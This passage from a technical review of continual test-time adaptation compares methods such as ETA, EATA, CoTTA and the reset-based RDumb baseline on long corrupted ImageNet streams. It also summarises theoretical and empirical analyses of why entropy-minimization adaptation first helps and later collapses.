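| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

Tent, SLR and CPL did worse than the source model on CIN-C. RPL, CoTTA and ETA did better than the source model, so they would have looked safe to anyone who tested only on CIN-C. ETA had the highest accuracy on CIN-C, ahead of EATA, and showed no sign of decline. On CCC-Medium, however, ETA scored 1.1%, which was 34 points below EATA and one point above random guessing (0.1%).

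SLR's results varied widely between streams. On CCC-Easy its mean was 22.2% with a standard deviation of 18.4 points, so it must have worked fairly well on some streams and failed on others.

EATA was the only trained method that stayed above the source model at every level. Periodic resetting, which Press and colleagues introduced in the same paper, did better still, with 38.9% on CCC-Medium. With a vision transformer, EATA beat the unadapted model on CIN-C (44.4% compared with 40.1%) but fell below it on CCC-Medium (38.5% compared with 42.0%). Press and colleagues tried to stabilize it by strengthening the penalty, but raising β from 2,000 to 3,000 cut accuracy to 27.8%, and raising it to 4,000 cut accuracy to 16.5%.

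Press and colleagues followed the original implementations, so these results are mostly for the methods as published. For CoTTA, they used the lower of the two published restoration rates, 0.1% of the weights per step. A lower learning rate might have delayed some of the collapses.

### Was it only the length?

CCC differs from CIN-C in several ways at once, so the table alone doesn't show that length exposed the collapses. A test by Sójka and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of length. They trained a student with CoTTA's loss and averaged teacher, but without its random restoration, on the usual sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions. After one pass its average accuracy was 27.3%, well above the source model's 18.0%. Over 20 passes the average was 7.9%. Both tests used the same corruptions, at the same difficulty and with the same abrupt changes, so repetition was enough to cause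 the collapse.

ETA's result is harder to explain. If ETA had kept an accuracy of 40% on a CCC-Medium stream until it collapsed, and then got everything wrong, it would have had to collapse after about 200,000 of the 7.5 million images to average 1.1%. Yet it processed all 750,000 images of CIN-C without collapsing. If the 1.1% does cover the whole stream, something besides length must have contributed, perhaps the mixing of two corruptions in each image.

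Lim and colleagues later reran many of the methods with their own set-up, and their results fit the explanation based on stream length better. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, again with ResNet-50.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| RoTTA | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
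| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |

By the same rough calculation, an average of 19.0% is consistent with ETA working for about 3.6 million images, nearly five times the length of CIN-C. Its results varied widely between streams, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. ETA's average is above the source model's, so by that measure it did not collapse on CCC-Medium, although it may well have been useless by the end of many streams.

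The rerun's results match the original's for CoTTA at the two easier levels and for ETA at the hardest. They differ for EATA on CCC-Hard, where Press and colleagues measured 8.7% and Lim and colleagues measured 0.8%, which is below the source model. Differences in how the two groups estimated the Fisher information could explain part of this gap. EATA's stability on the hardest streams is therefore less certain than it appears from the first table.

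RoTTA had succeeded on streams with runs of one class, but on CCC, where the classes are well mixed, it performed far worse than the source model on even the easiest streams.

### The gain that needed no training

Recomputing the normalization statistics raised accuracy at every level of CCC, by 5.3 to 10.6 points, and never led to collapse, which makes it a more demanding baseline than the source model. Every trained method in the first table also recomputes the statistics, so the difference between its score and the one in the second row is the effect of training. On CCC-Easy, ETA beat the source model by 7.3 points but scored 1.2 points lower than recomputing the statistics alone. EATA's training added 5.6 points on CCC-Easy, 7.5 on CCC-Medium and 1.9 on CCC-Hard.

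SAR beat the source model at all three levels in Lim and colleagues' rerun, but it scored lower than recomputed statistics did in Press and colleagues' study. The source model's scores differ by less than half a point between the two studies. SAR's lower scores suggest that its training did more harm than good on these streams, even though it never collapsed.

Recomputing statistics from each batch is safe on CCC because of how the benchmark builds its batches. It draws images at random from the validation set, so a batch of 64 contains many classes, and nearly all the images in a batch have the same mixture of corruptions. The same calculation failed when Gong and colleagues sorted the images by class, a condition CCC does not include.

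### How far the results reach

CCC's corruptions are synthetic. *AR TTA* (2023) cautions that real changes in conditions may look very different, and points to a driving benchmark built for that reason. Press and colleagues also tried a second family of synthetic corruptions, 12 effects that account for a scene's depth and geometry. They joined these into streams like CIN-C, where ETA and CoTTA again outperformed the source model, scoring 42.7% and 37.6% against its 31.5%. But they did not build a stream of these corruptions as long as CCC.

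The photographs also repeat. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so a stream of 7.5 million uses each one about 150 times. Random crops, flips and changing corruptions make the copies differ, but a deployed camera would keep recording new scenes.

The difficulty levels are specific to one network. CCC-Hard is nearly impossible for a standard ResNet-50, while an unadapted vision transformer reaches 22.0% accuracy. Press and colleagues found that the transformer's accuracy also stays fairly constant along the streams, so the calibration still removes most of the jumps in difficulty. The number of classes may also affect whether a method collapses, since they ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without a collapse, though this conflicts with some other experiments.

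Each stream changes at a fixed pace. Lim and colleagues also made a variant in which each corruption lasts a random length of time. ETA's accuracy barely changed on an easy stream, from 43.5% to 43.2%, but rose from 0.4% to 1.8% on a hard one. ETA was still a poor choice on the hard stream, but the result shows that the timing of the changes can affect how badly a method does.

Some later studies have used shorter streams, although CCC was designed to provide long ones. *RDumb++* (2026) used medium streams of a million images. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) used splits of only 50,000 images, the number CIN-C has for a single corruption. If those images are consecutive and come from the slowest streams, they cover ten points of a path that averages 34 points on CCC-Medium, so the stream ends before the first transition is complete.

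## Resetting every 1,000 steps: the RDumb baseline and the case against it (2023)

Press and colleagues responded to the collapses on CCC with a very simple method called RDumb. It adapts the model with ETA's loss, which is EATA's loss without the weight penalty, and resets all the trained weights to their source values after every 1,000 updates. With ResNet-50, RDumb had the highest average accuracy at every level of CCC. The name refers to GDumb, a 2020 baseline that raised similar doubts about progress in ordinary continual learning.

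### The algorithm

For each batch of 64 images, RDumb takes three steps:

1. It recomputes the normalization statistics from the batch and predicts the labels.
2. It skips pictures whose predictions are too uncertain or too similar to earlier ones, and takes one gradient step on the rest to update the normalization scales and shifts.
3. If the number of steps so far is a multiple of T = 1,000, it copies the source values back.

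An interval of 1,000 steps covers 64,000 images, so a CCC stream contains about 117 resets. On a medium stream at the middle speed, the average change from one corruption to the next takes about 68,000 images, or roughly one reset per change. The method receives no signal when a change begins, so a reset can fall anywhere within it.

Resets add almost no overhead. Lim and colleagues count 53,100 weights trained during adaptation, out of ResNet-50's 25.5 million, and a spare copy of those 53,100 takes about 0.2 megabytes.

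Each reset removes the effect of earlier images on the weights, so harmful weight changes can last for at most 1,000 steps. A deployment of any length becomes a series of short runs from the same starting weights. Short tests are therefore a much better guide to RDumb's performance than they were to Tent's, provided they cover the conditions found in deployment. Resetting doesn't guarantee that each short run improves on the source model.

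Press and colleagues describe RDumb as the first use of resets to prevent collapse. Tent and MEMO had used resets to adapt the model to each input separately. SAR's recovery step also resets a collapsing model, but only when its average entropy becomes very low, so RDumb's novelty is its fixed schedule.

### Results beside ETA and EATA

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50. CIN-3DCC is the stream of corruptions that account for a scene's depth.

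| Stream | ETA | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN-C | 43.8 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| CIN-3DCC | 42.7 | 43.6 | 45.2 |
| CCC-Easy | 41.4 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| CCC-Medium | 1.1 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| CCC-Hard | 0.2 | 8.7 | 9.6 |

RDumb and ETA use the same loss and train the same weights, so comparing them best isolates the effect of resetting. Resetting raised accuracy by 37.8 points on CCC-Medium and by 2.7 points on CIN-C, where ETA had shown no sign of collapse. RDumb's training also helped, since its accuracy on CCC was 2.8 to 11.0 points higher than with recomputed statistics alone.

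RDumb's lead over EATA is smaller and depends partly on tuning. On CCC-Hard the lead is 0.9 points, while RDumb's standard deviation across the nine streams is 1.6. EATA with a penalty strength of β = 100 is arguably the fairer comparison, because Press and colleagues tuned that value and RDumb's reset interval on the same held-out corruptions. With this setting, EATA slightly beat RDumb on CIN-C but fell well behind on CCC-Hard. RDumb used the same interval throughout, and neither β = 100 nor the usual β = 2,000 matched it on all the streams.

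RDumb was also less sensitive to the entropy threshold than EATA, and it beat EATA at every value tested. At 0.3 ln 1000, for example, RDumb averaged 33.1% over the three levels of CCC and EATA averaged 29.9%. RDumb did not collapse even at 0.7 ln 1000, where EATA had collapsed.

### Nine networks

Press and colleagues then ran both methods on nine networks without retuning. Three of the networks had been trained for robustness on artificially altered pictures. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

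| Network | Source, Medium | EATA, Medium | RDumb, Medium | EATA, Hard | RDumb, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.2 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 17.3 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-50, altered pictures | 27.9 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 17.7 | 14.7 |
| ResNet-50, more kinds of alteration | 38.9 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 30.3 | 29.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, altered pictures | 47.8 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 36.3 | 35.6 |
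| ViT-B/16 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 8.6 | 23.8 |
| MaxViT-T | 45.1 | 47.1 | 49.9 | 15.4 | 22.0 |
| Swin-T | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

On CCC-Medium, RDumb won on seven of the nine networks by an average of 4.5 points and lost on the other two by an average of 0.25. The largest gap was on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. EATA did worse than the source model there, and worse still with a stronger penalty, while RDumb beat the source model by 8.2 points.

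The results on CCC-Hard are more even, with five wins for RDumb and four for EATA. All three networks trained on altered pictures did better with EATA, one by 3 points. A penalty can therefore work better than resets if the network already handles corruption fairly well.

With Swin-T, RDumb also scored below the source model on CCC-Hard, at 8.0% against 9.3%. This counts as a collapse by Press and colleagues' own definition, even though no harmful update could last more than 1,000 steps. If adaptation does more harm than good within those steps, resetting afterward only stops the harm from growing.

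Class collapse can also begin between resets. Lim and colleagues tracked how often ResNet-50 predicted ten classes on CCC-Hard. With ETA alone, the model eventually stopped predicting any of them. With resets, it kept predicting them, but the mix of predicted classes remained unstable and somewhat biased.

### Why it works

RDumb works because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. Press and colleagues restarted ETA for each combination of held-out corruption and severity. Its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or roughly 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore lowers accuracy for a short period but prevents a long decline.

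This pattern creates a best interval. Suppose that after each reset accuracy climbs evenly from 30% to 50% over 200 steps, then falls by one point every 200 steps. For an interval of T steps, with T at least 200, the average accuracy in per cent is

51 − 2,100/T − T/400

The term 2,100/T is the average accuracy lost while the model climbs again after each reset, and T/400 is the average accuracy lost to the decline. Average accuracy is 40.0% for T = 200, 46.4% for T = 1,000 and about 45% for T = 2,000. It is highest at about 917 steps, where accuracy just before the reset has fallen to the average for the whole cycle, so any further steps would lower that average. An operator without labels can't see when that point arrives, so RDumb needs an interval fixed in advance.

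Press and colleagues chose the interval on the four held-out corruptions. They joined these at the highest severity, repeated the sequence until it reached 750,000 images, and ran it in every possible order:

| Interval T, in steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 125 | 42.1% |
| 250 | 44.4% |
| 500 | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 46.7% |
| 1,500 | 46.5% |
| 2,000 | 46.4% |

Within the tested range, resetting too often hurt accuracy more than resetting too rarely. With an interval of 125 steps, ETA is reset before it reaches its peak, and accuracy was 4.6 points lower than with the best interval. Doubling the best interval lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The sweep stops at 2,000 steps, however, so it doesn't show how long the interval can get before accuracy drops substantially. With no resets at all, ETA's accuracy on CCC-Medium was 1.1%.

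The search for a reset interval needed labelled images, which an operator may not have. But the interval it found on four abruptly changing corruptions also worked on the smooth changes of CCC, and on CCC-Medium, resetting at that interval beat the source model on all nine networks.

### The same rate of restoration, all at once

In the version of CoTTA that Press and colleagues tested, each weight has a 0.1% chance of returning to its source value at each step. RDumb resets all its trained weights to their source values every 1,000 steps. Both methods restore an average of 0.1% of the trained weights per step, but CoTTA scored 7.7% on CCC-Medium and RDumb scored 38.9%.

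The two schedules allow different amounts of drift. If training pushes every weight away from its source value by the same amount g at each step, CoTTA's weights settle at an average distance of 999g. With RDumb, the distance grows from 0 to 1,000g before each reset, so it averages about 500g.

A more important difference is probably that a full reset removes the faulty pseudo-labels and their effects together. When CoTTA restores a few weights, the other 99.9% keep their adapted values, so the model's predictions stay much the same. If those predictions are wrong, training on them soon makes the restored weights reproduce the same errors.

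An experiment by Sójka and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a student on CCC with CoTTA's loss and averaged teacher but no restoration, and it scored 1.6%. The complete CoTTA scored 8.3% in their tests, still well below the source model. Scattered restoration seems to have limited the damage without stopping it, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

RDumb and CoTTA differ in more than their restoration schedules, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the schedule. CoTTA trains all 25.5 million weights to match a teacher's predictions, with a learning rate of 0.01. RDumb trains 53,100 weights by entropy minimization, with a learning rate of 0.00025. At 0.1% per step, CoTTA restores about 25,500 weights and RDumb restores an average of 53. Press and colleagues do not report a controlled test, which would apply both schedules to the same loss and the same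 weights, for example by adding scattered restoration to ETA.

### How much accuracy a reset costs

Lim and colleagues object that RDumb resets the model whether or not it is about to collapse, and that accuracy drops sharply when a reset interrupts successful adaptation. To measure this drop on CCC-Hard, they compared RDumb's average accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with that over the ten batches after.

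About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points. The others raised it by an average of 4.32 points. Averaged over all resets, the immediate effect was a loss of about 2 points. The average drop was larger than RDumb's overall accuracy on these streams, 9.77%, so the harmful resets must have come mostly when the model's accuracy was unusually high.

They then measured recovery from a harmful reset by counting the batches until accuracy matched that of the best of the ten batches before the reset, recording 1,000 if it never did. The average was 214 batches, close to the 200 steps that ETA needed to reach its peak in the earlier study.

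Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of all adaptation steps. But the 214-batch recovery time applies only to resets that lowered accuracy. If those are 40% of all resets, recovery takes up about 9% of the steps. The recovery target is also demanding because it is the best accuracy from ten batches. With only 64 images per batch, that can be several points above the model's underlying accuracy by luck.

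If accuracy starts 11.55 points too low after a harmful reset and recovers evenly over 214 batches, the reset lowers average accuracy over its 1,000-step interval by roughly 1.2 points. With 40% of resets harmful, the loss over the whole stream is roughly 0.5 points. In the same study, ETA scored 0.3% on CCC-Hard without resets and 9.8% with them, so the loss from harmful resets was small compared with the benefit. But an average over 7.5 million images hides the temporary drops of 11.55 points, which could matter a great deal in a car or a hospital even if they lasted only a few minutes.

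### Losing what the model has learned

A full reset also discards useful changes, which matters most if old conditions return. Lim and colleagues tested this by repeating four ImageNet-C corruptions (three kinds of noise and a loss of contrast) 20 times. Each round has 20,000 images, or about 313 batches, so RDumb's first reset comes early in the fourth round. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

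| Round | ETA | ETA with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 35.8 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 36.7 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 36.8 | 35.7 |
| 6 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| 7 | 36.5 | 32.0 |

The reset returned the model to its first-round accuracy, but the model regained most of the loss by the next round. Accuracy also dropped around each later reset and sometimes took two rounds to recover. Over all 20 rounds, resetting lowered ETA's average accuracy from 35.9% to 34.7%, so the objection is correct here.

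On another recurring stream, made of clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches in 109 classes, ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% in the first round to 34.2% in the last. With resets, its accuracy in the last round was 41.6%, and its average over all rounds was 4.2 points higher than without them. A reset may therefore discard mostly useful or mostly harmful changes to the model, and an operator without labels cannot reliably tell which. Resets look like a reasonable precaution with ETA, because they raised its accuracy by 20 points on the longer CCC-Medium streams in Lim and colleagues' experiments.

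### One interval for every pace of change

Lim and colleagues also argue that a fixed interval suits only streams that change at regular intervals. CCC includes streams that change at different speeds, which allows a partial check of this claim. The table shows their results for RDumb in per cent, averaged over three orders of the corruptions.

| Images at each point of a transition | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
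|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 8.0 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 9.8 |
| 5,000 | 50.4 | 41.1 | 11.5 |

RDumb did somewhat worse on faster streams, but probably not mainly because its reset interval was a poor match for their speed. EATA has no reset interval, and its accuracy varied with speed by about as much on the easy and medium streams. One interval may work at all three speeds because the model recovers quickly after each reset. ETA needs about 12,800 images to adapt after a reset, a little over a third of an average CCC-Medium transition at the fastest speed and less than a tenth at the slowest.

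RDumb's resets sometimes helped less when the corruptions changed at irregular intervals. On an easy stream, the gain from adding resets to ETA shrank from 6.1 points to 4.2 when each corruption lasted for a random time. On a hard stream, it grew slightly, from 9.1 to 10.1. Resets helped ROID less, a method that already keeps its weights near the source model by mixing some of the source weights back in. They raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% on the regular hard stream but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% on the irregular one. A method that is already fairly stable gains less from a reset and can still lose what it has learned.

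Better timing may not remove resetting's disadvantage on recurring streams. Hoang and colleagues tried several reset frequencies, including a reset at each change of conditions, which requires knowing when conditions change. Their own method, PeTTA, had a lower error in every case. However, they added the resets to RoTTA instead of ETA, so they did not test RDumb as published.

The best interval also depends on the method. When Lim and colleagues added fixed resets to their own system, which pulls the weights towards values saved earlier in the stream, resetting every 1,000 steps gave only 16.0% on CCC-Easy, while resetting every 10,000 steps gave 49.9%. An interval of 1,000 suits ETA's quick rise and slow decline, but an operator using another method would have to find a new one.

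Some later methods avoid this search by using the model's own predictions to decide when to reset. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) tested such a trigger without the rest of its method. The trigger removed the need to tune T, but it only matched RDumb at its best interval, with little or no gain in accuracy.

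## Why adaptation first helps and then harms: three analyses (2023–2024)

Resetting works because ETA's accuracy climbs for about 200 steps and then declines more slowly than it rose. The loss function doesn't change at the peak, and in that experiment the corruption didn't either, so it isn't obvious why the same kind of update first helps and then harms. Three analyses offer explanations: a two-dimensional model, theorems about a two-class classifier, and an experiment on the internal features of ResNet-50.

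### Two clouds of points

In an appendix to *RDumb*, Press and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in accuracy with inputs of two numbers each. Two equally common classes form clouds of points centred at −1 and +1 on one axis, each with a variance of 1 along that axis and 0.03 across it. The clouds overlap, so the best straight boundary classifies only about 84% of the clean points correctly. To imitate a corruption, they rotated the data by 20 degrees and added random noise, most of it roughly at right angles to the line between the classes.

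The classifier has a batch normalization layer followed by a linear layer, which computes a score z:

z = w₁γ₁x̂₁ + w₂γ₂x̂₂

Here x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the normalized inputs. The classifier predicts one class with high confidence when z is large and positive, and the other when z is large and negative. Press and colleagues trained this classifier on clean points and then ran Tent on the corrupted ones for 60,000 steps, with all 300,000 points in a single batch. Tent changed only the scales γ₁ and γ₂.

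The ratio of the two scales sets the direction onto which the model projects the data, and their overall size sets its confidence. Suppose the source model adds the two inputs, so that the class differences reinforce each other and the noise cancels. If γ₂ falls to zero, the model uses only x̂₁, which contains both class information and noise. If γ₂ turns negative, the model subtracts one input from the other, and its output is mostly noise.

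Press and colleagues compared two runs of Tent that differed only in the variance of the noise across the class axis. With a variance of 4, Tent moved the scales to a region of high accuracy, and they stayed there. With a variance of 25, the scales reached the same region, so accuracy rose at first, but they kept moving and ended at a point with low entropy and low accuracy.

Entropy minimization favors directions with strong noise because any large score gives a confident prediction. Entropy falls from 0.58 at a score of 1 to 0.04 at a score of 5. Ignoring the rotations, the corrupted points have a standard deviation of about 1.5 along the class axis. Across it, the standard deviation is about 2 in the stable run and 5 in the unstable one, so a classifier that relies on the noise produces much larger scores in the unstable run. The noise has the wider spread even in the stable run, so comparing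 the spreads doesn't show where adaptation becomes unstable. According to Press and colleagues, the outcome depends on the directions of signal and noise as well as their variances.

The data are symmetrical and the model has no trainable shift, so even after its accuracy collapses, the model should still assign about half the points to each class rather than show class collapse.

### Weights that grow after the damage

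Once the direction has settled, the model can still lower its entropy by enlarging both scales. Doubling them turns a score of 5 into 10, and no finite size minimizes the entropy. The two-dimensional model therefore predicts that the trained weights will keep growing.

Press and colleagues tested this prediction by running ETA without resets on CCC-Medium with ResNet-50. The trained weights grew in every layer and were still growing long after accuracy had collapsed. But a close-up of the early part of the run shows no visible growth, even well after the collapse. They conclude that regularizing the weights is not enough to prevent collapse, since a penalty on large weights has little effect before the weights have grown. In their trials on a vision transformer, a stronger EATA penalty lowered accuracy further, which also suggests that regularization is not enough.

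But the weights can move away from their source values without changing in overall size. In the two-dimensional model, moving the scales from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) leaves their size unchanged but puts them 1.08 from where they started, and the model then reads the data along a different direction. EATA's penalty measures this distance, so it would resist the change. In Press and colleagues' own tests with ResNet-50, EATA did not collapse on the CCC streams where ETA did. The late growth therefore doesn't show that penalties on distance are useless.

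### A class mean that drifts towards its neighbour

Hoang and colleagues analysed a different failure, in which one class disappears from the predictions. Each input is a single number drawn from one of two Gaussian distributions, class 0 with mean μ₀ and class 1 with mean μ₁. The classes make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the stream. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and predicts the class under which the input is more likely. It starts with the true values and then updates them from its own predictions. After predicting class 0, it moves its estimate of that class's mean:

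μ̂₀ ← (1 − α)μ̂₀ + α · (mean of the inputs it labels 0)

The update rate α plays the same part as 1 − β in CoTTA's averaged teacher.

Hoang and colleagues then interfere by changing some correct predictions of class 1 to class 0. They measure the resulting error by

ε = Pr(true class is 1, given that the prediction is 0)

and call it the false negative rate. That term usually means the share of class 1 inputs that a model misses, whereas ε is the share of "class 0" predictions that are wrong.

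**Lemma 1** relates ε to how often the model predicts class 0:

Pr(prediction is 0) = p₀/(1 − ε)

In this set-up, the model never labels a class 0 input as 1, so it predicts 0 for every class 0 input, and these inputs make up a share 1 − ε of its predictions of 0. The model therefore stops predicting class 1 if and only if ε rises to p₁.

**Lemma 2** describes the model after that point. Its class 0 now covers the whole data set, with

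mean = p₀μ₀ + p₁μ₁

variance = p₀σ₀² + p₁σ₁² + p₀p₁(μ₀ − μ₁)²

where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the two classes.

**Theorem 1** tracks the route to this state. Let dₜ be the distance at step t from the expected estimate of class 0's mean to the true mean of class 1. Then

dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ αp₀(|μ₀ − μ₁| − dₜ₋₁/(1 − εₜ))

When the right-hand side is negative, the estimate is moving towards the other class.

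**Corollary 1** rearranges this into a condition on the error rate:

p₁ ≥ εₜ > 1 − dₜ₋₁/|μ₀ − μ₁|

Hoang and colleagues state that the model collapses if this holds for enough consecutive steps, with εₜ never decreasing and tending to p₁.

For example, take means of 0 and 2, equally common classes and α = 0.05. The distance starts at 2. If ε is 0.1, the first step changes it by 0.05 × 0.5 × (2 − 2/0.9), or about −0.006. The steps get smaller as the distance approaches 2(1 − ε), where the right-hand side of the theorem is zero:

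| Error rate ε | Inputs that the model labels 0 | Final estimate of class 0's mean | Distance from class 1's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A steady error rate of 0.1 moves the estimated mean from 0 to 0.2, where it stays. The estimate reaches 1, the mean of all the data, only in the last row, so collapse requires ε to keep rising until it reaches 0.5. The final distance doesn't depend on the update rate α, so a slower update delays the drift without changing where it ends.

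The example also shows why the corollary needs its added condition that εₜ tends to p₁. With ε constant at 0.1, the distance approaches 1.8 from above without reaching it, so the inequality always holds but the model doesn't collapse. The condition rules out this case, but by Lemma 1, assuming it already amounts to assuming collapse. The theorems describe how rising errors affect the class means, but they don't prove that the errors will rise.

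### What makes the errors rise

Hoang and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence with a simulation. They drew 6,000 inputs from two classes with means 0 and 2 and variances of 1, and fed them to the classifier in batches of ten. At every step they flipped 10% of the correct class 1 predictions. Although this proportion stayed fixed, ε rose until the model put every input in class 0. The merged class matched the mean of 1 and variance of 2 that Lemma 2 gives for this case. Without the flips, the same classifier stayed accurate.

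The likely reason is that the boundary between the classes moves with the estimated means. When the estimated mean of class 0 reaches 0.2, the midpoint between the two means moves from 1.0 to 1.1, and the share of class 1 inputs below it rises from 15.9% to 18.4%. The classifier therefore adds its own mistakes to those that Hoang and colleagues inject.

The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The class shares and the two distributions stay fixed, so conditions never change.
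- The classifier starts with the correct means and variances, which leaves adaptation nothing to improve.
- It treats the two classes as equally likely.
- All errors go one way, from class 1 to class 0.
- The mislabelled inputs are typical members of class 1, with an average of μ₁.

The last assumption matters a great deal because ordinary mistakes happen near the boundary. In the example, the class 1 inputs below 1 average about 0.47, far from the class mean of 2. All the inputs below 1 together average −0.17, so ordinary overlap would push the estimate for class 0 slightly away from class 1, which helps explain why the classifier was stable without flips. The theory applies to worse mistakes, in which the model puts clear examples of one class into another. Hoang and colleagues use the flips to represent the effects of severe corruption and of batches with few classes.

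Hoang and colleagues compared the theory with RoTTA's behavior after 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C. By then, the model labeled almost every animal "deer" and the vehicles "airplane". Classes with more similar features in the source model were more likely to merge. They connect this to the gap |μ₀ − μ₁| in Theorem 1, but dividing both sides of the theorem by the gap removes it, so drift as a fraction of the gap doesn't depend on how far apart the classes are. Similar classes would be at greater risk only if the model confused them more often, which raises ε. That is plausible for real images. The analysis led Hoang and colleagues to develop PeTTA, a method that adjusts its anchoring as the model drifts.

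### Tighter clusters in the wrong place

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues looked for the turning point in a real network, ResNet-50. They studied its embeddings, the features that reach the last layer. Tent doesn't train that layer, so the layer still works best when the embeddings of each class lie where those of the training images did.

Press and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 iterations on corrupted ImageNet images from ImageNet-C and two similar datasets. They split each run at its highest accuracy into a success phase and a failure phase. Because ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, they measured the embeddings on only 16 classes, which cover about a fifth of the images. They then grouped these embeddings into 16 clusters using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that doesn't use labels.

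They tracked two quantities. The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For each embedding it is

(b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. The other quantity, which they call shift distance, measures whether the clusters are in the right place. It pairs each cluster centre with the average embedding of one class of clean images, choosing the pairs that lie closest overall, and averages the distances between them.

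The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, in both phases. During the successful phase, the shift distance hardly changed, and the more the silhouette score rose, the more accuracy improved (correlation 0.70). During the failing phase, the clusters moved away from the clean class averages, and the farther they moved, the more accuracy fell (correlation −0.79).

On this account, entropy minimization keeps pulling the model's representations of similar images together throughout adaptation. This grouping helps while the groups stay where the last layer can recognize them, but accuracy falls as they keep moving. The correlations don't prove that the movement causes the drop in accuracy, because they compare data sets of different difficulty, and severe corruption could cause both. There is at least a mechanism by which it could, since the last layer is fixed and can't adjust to the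 groups' new positions.

Press and colleagues compare entropy minimization to Expectation–Maximization, a clustering procedure that alternates between assigning points to clusters and refitting the clusters to their points. In entropy minimization, the points also move, because each update changes the embeddings. In a small demonstration with movable points, clusters that started at the right centres ended up matching the right classes. When the starting centres were slightly off, the points first formed good clusters and then converged to clusters that mixed the classes.

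Grouping also explains why Tent kept most of its gain in the earlier experiment, which removed the pictures that the source model classified correctly. Misclassified pictures of the same class can still have similar embeddings, and pulling them together can improve features that other pictures share. Removing the most confident pictures instead, whether right or wrong, also reduced the gain only slightly. These runs lasted only 1,000 iterations, so they cover the early gains but don't test whether correct predictions help delay the later decline.

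### Counting label flips

An operator can rarely use either measure. Shift distance requires class averages from the training distribution, and silhouette scores aren't comparable between data sets with different numbers or mixtures of classes. Press and colleagues therefore use a substitute that needs only predictions. They record the source model's predictions on 1,000 pictures, adapt the model, and count the changes in predicted class, which they call label flips.

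If the embeddings already form clear groups, entropy minimization should flip few predictions. Poorly grouped embeddings move more, and more of their predictions flip. Across the data sets tested, the number of flips was closely related to both the initial silhouette score and the source model's accuracy.

To turn flips into an accuracy estimate, they add up the initial confidence percentiles of the flipped pictures, so that a flip counts for more if the model was confident at first. With x as this total, the estimated accuracy in per cent is

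0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

A total of 0 gives an estimated accuracy of 75.7%, close to ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images. A total of 200 (for example, 400 flips with an average percentile of 0.5) gives 26.1%. Fitting the curve required labelled images, some clean and some with held-out corruptions. Across 23 data sets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method. The error was 2.8 points on the first 25,000 images of the CCC streams but 21.6 on a set of natural photographs chosen to mislead classifiers.

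These estimates concern the source model's accuracy on the current data. Press and colleagues obtain them with RDumb over the 1,000 steps before its first reset. They indicate how hard the conditions are, but they don't detect collapse in a model that has adapted for weeks, because a model that already gives every image the same label would produce no new flips.

CIFAR-10-C is an exception. Adaptation flipped an average of only zero to five labels per corruption, and the method's estimate for the clean images was wrong by 16.6 points. The small number of flips is consistent with Tent's stability on the very long CIFAR-10-C stream. Stability on small data sets may just mean that entropy minimization changes very little there.

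### Where the explanations agree and differ

All three analyses produce a decline even when conditions stay fixed. A changing stream can worsen the decline, but the decline can occur without one, and without small batches or runs of one class. Two of the analyses also reproduce the early gain. Hoang and colleagues' theory covers only the harm because their classifier starts with the correct answer.

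The analyses differ on how much wrong pseudo-labels matter. In the Gaussian theory they drive the whole process, but in *The Entropy Enigma* Tent improved even though every prediction in its training set was wrong at the start. The pattern of the mistakes may explain part of the difference. Errors that all go from one class to another pull a class mean steadily in one direction, while errors spread over 1,000 classes may partly cancel. The experiment's length could also matter, since it ended before slow drift would have shown.

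They also lead to different end states. Hoang and colleagues' classifier stops predicting a class, as RoTTA did on CIFAR-10-C, while the two-dimensional model still predicts both classes but misclassifies many points.

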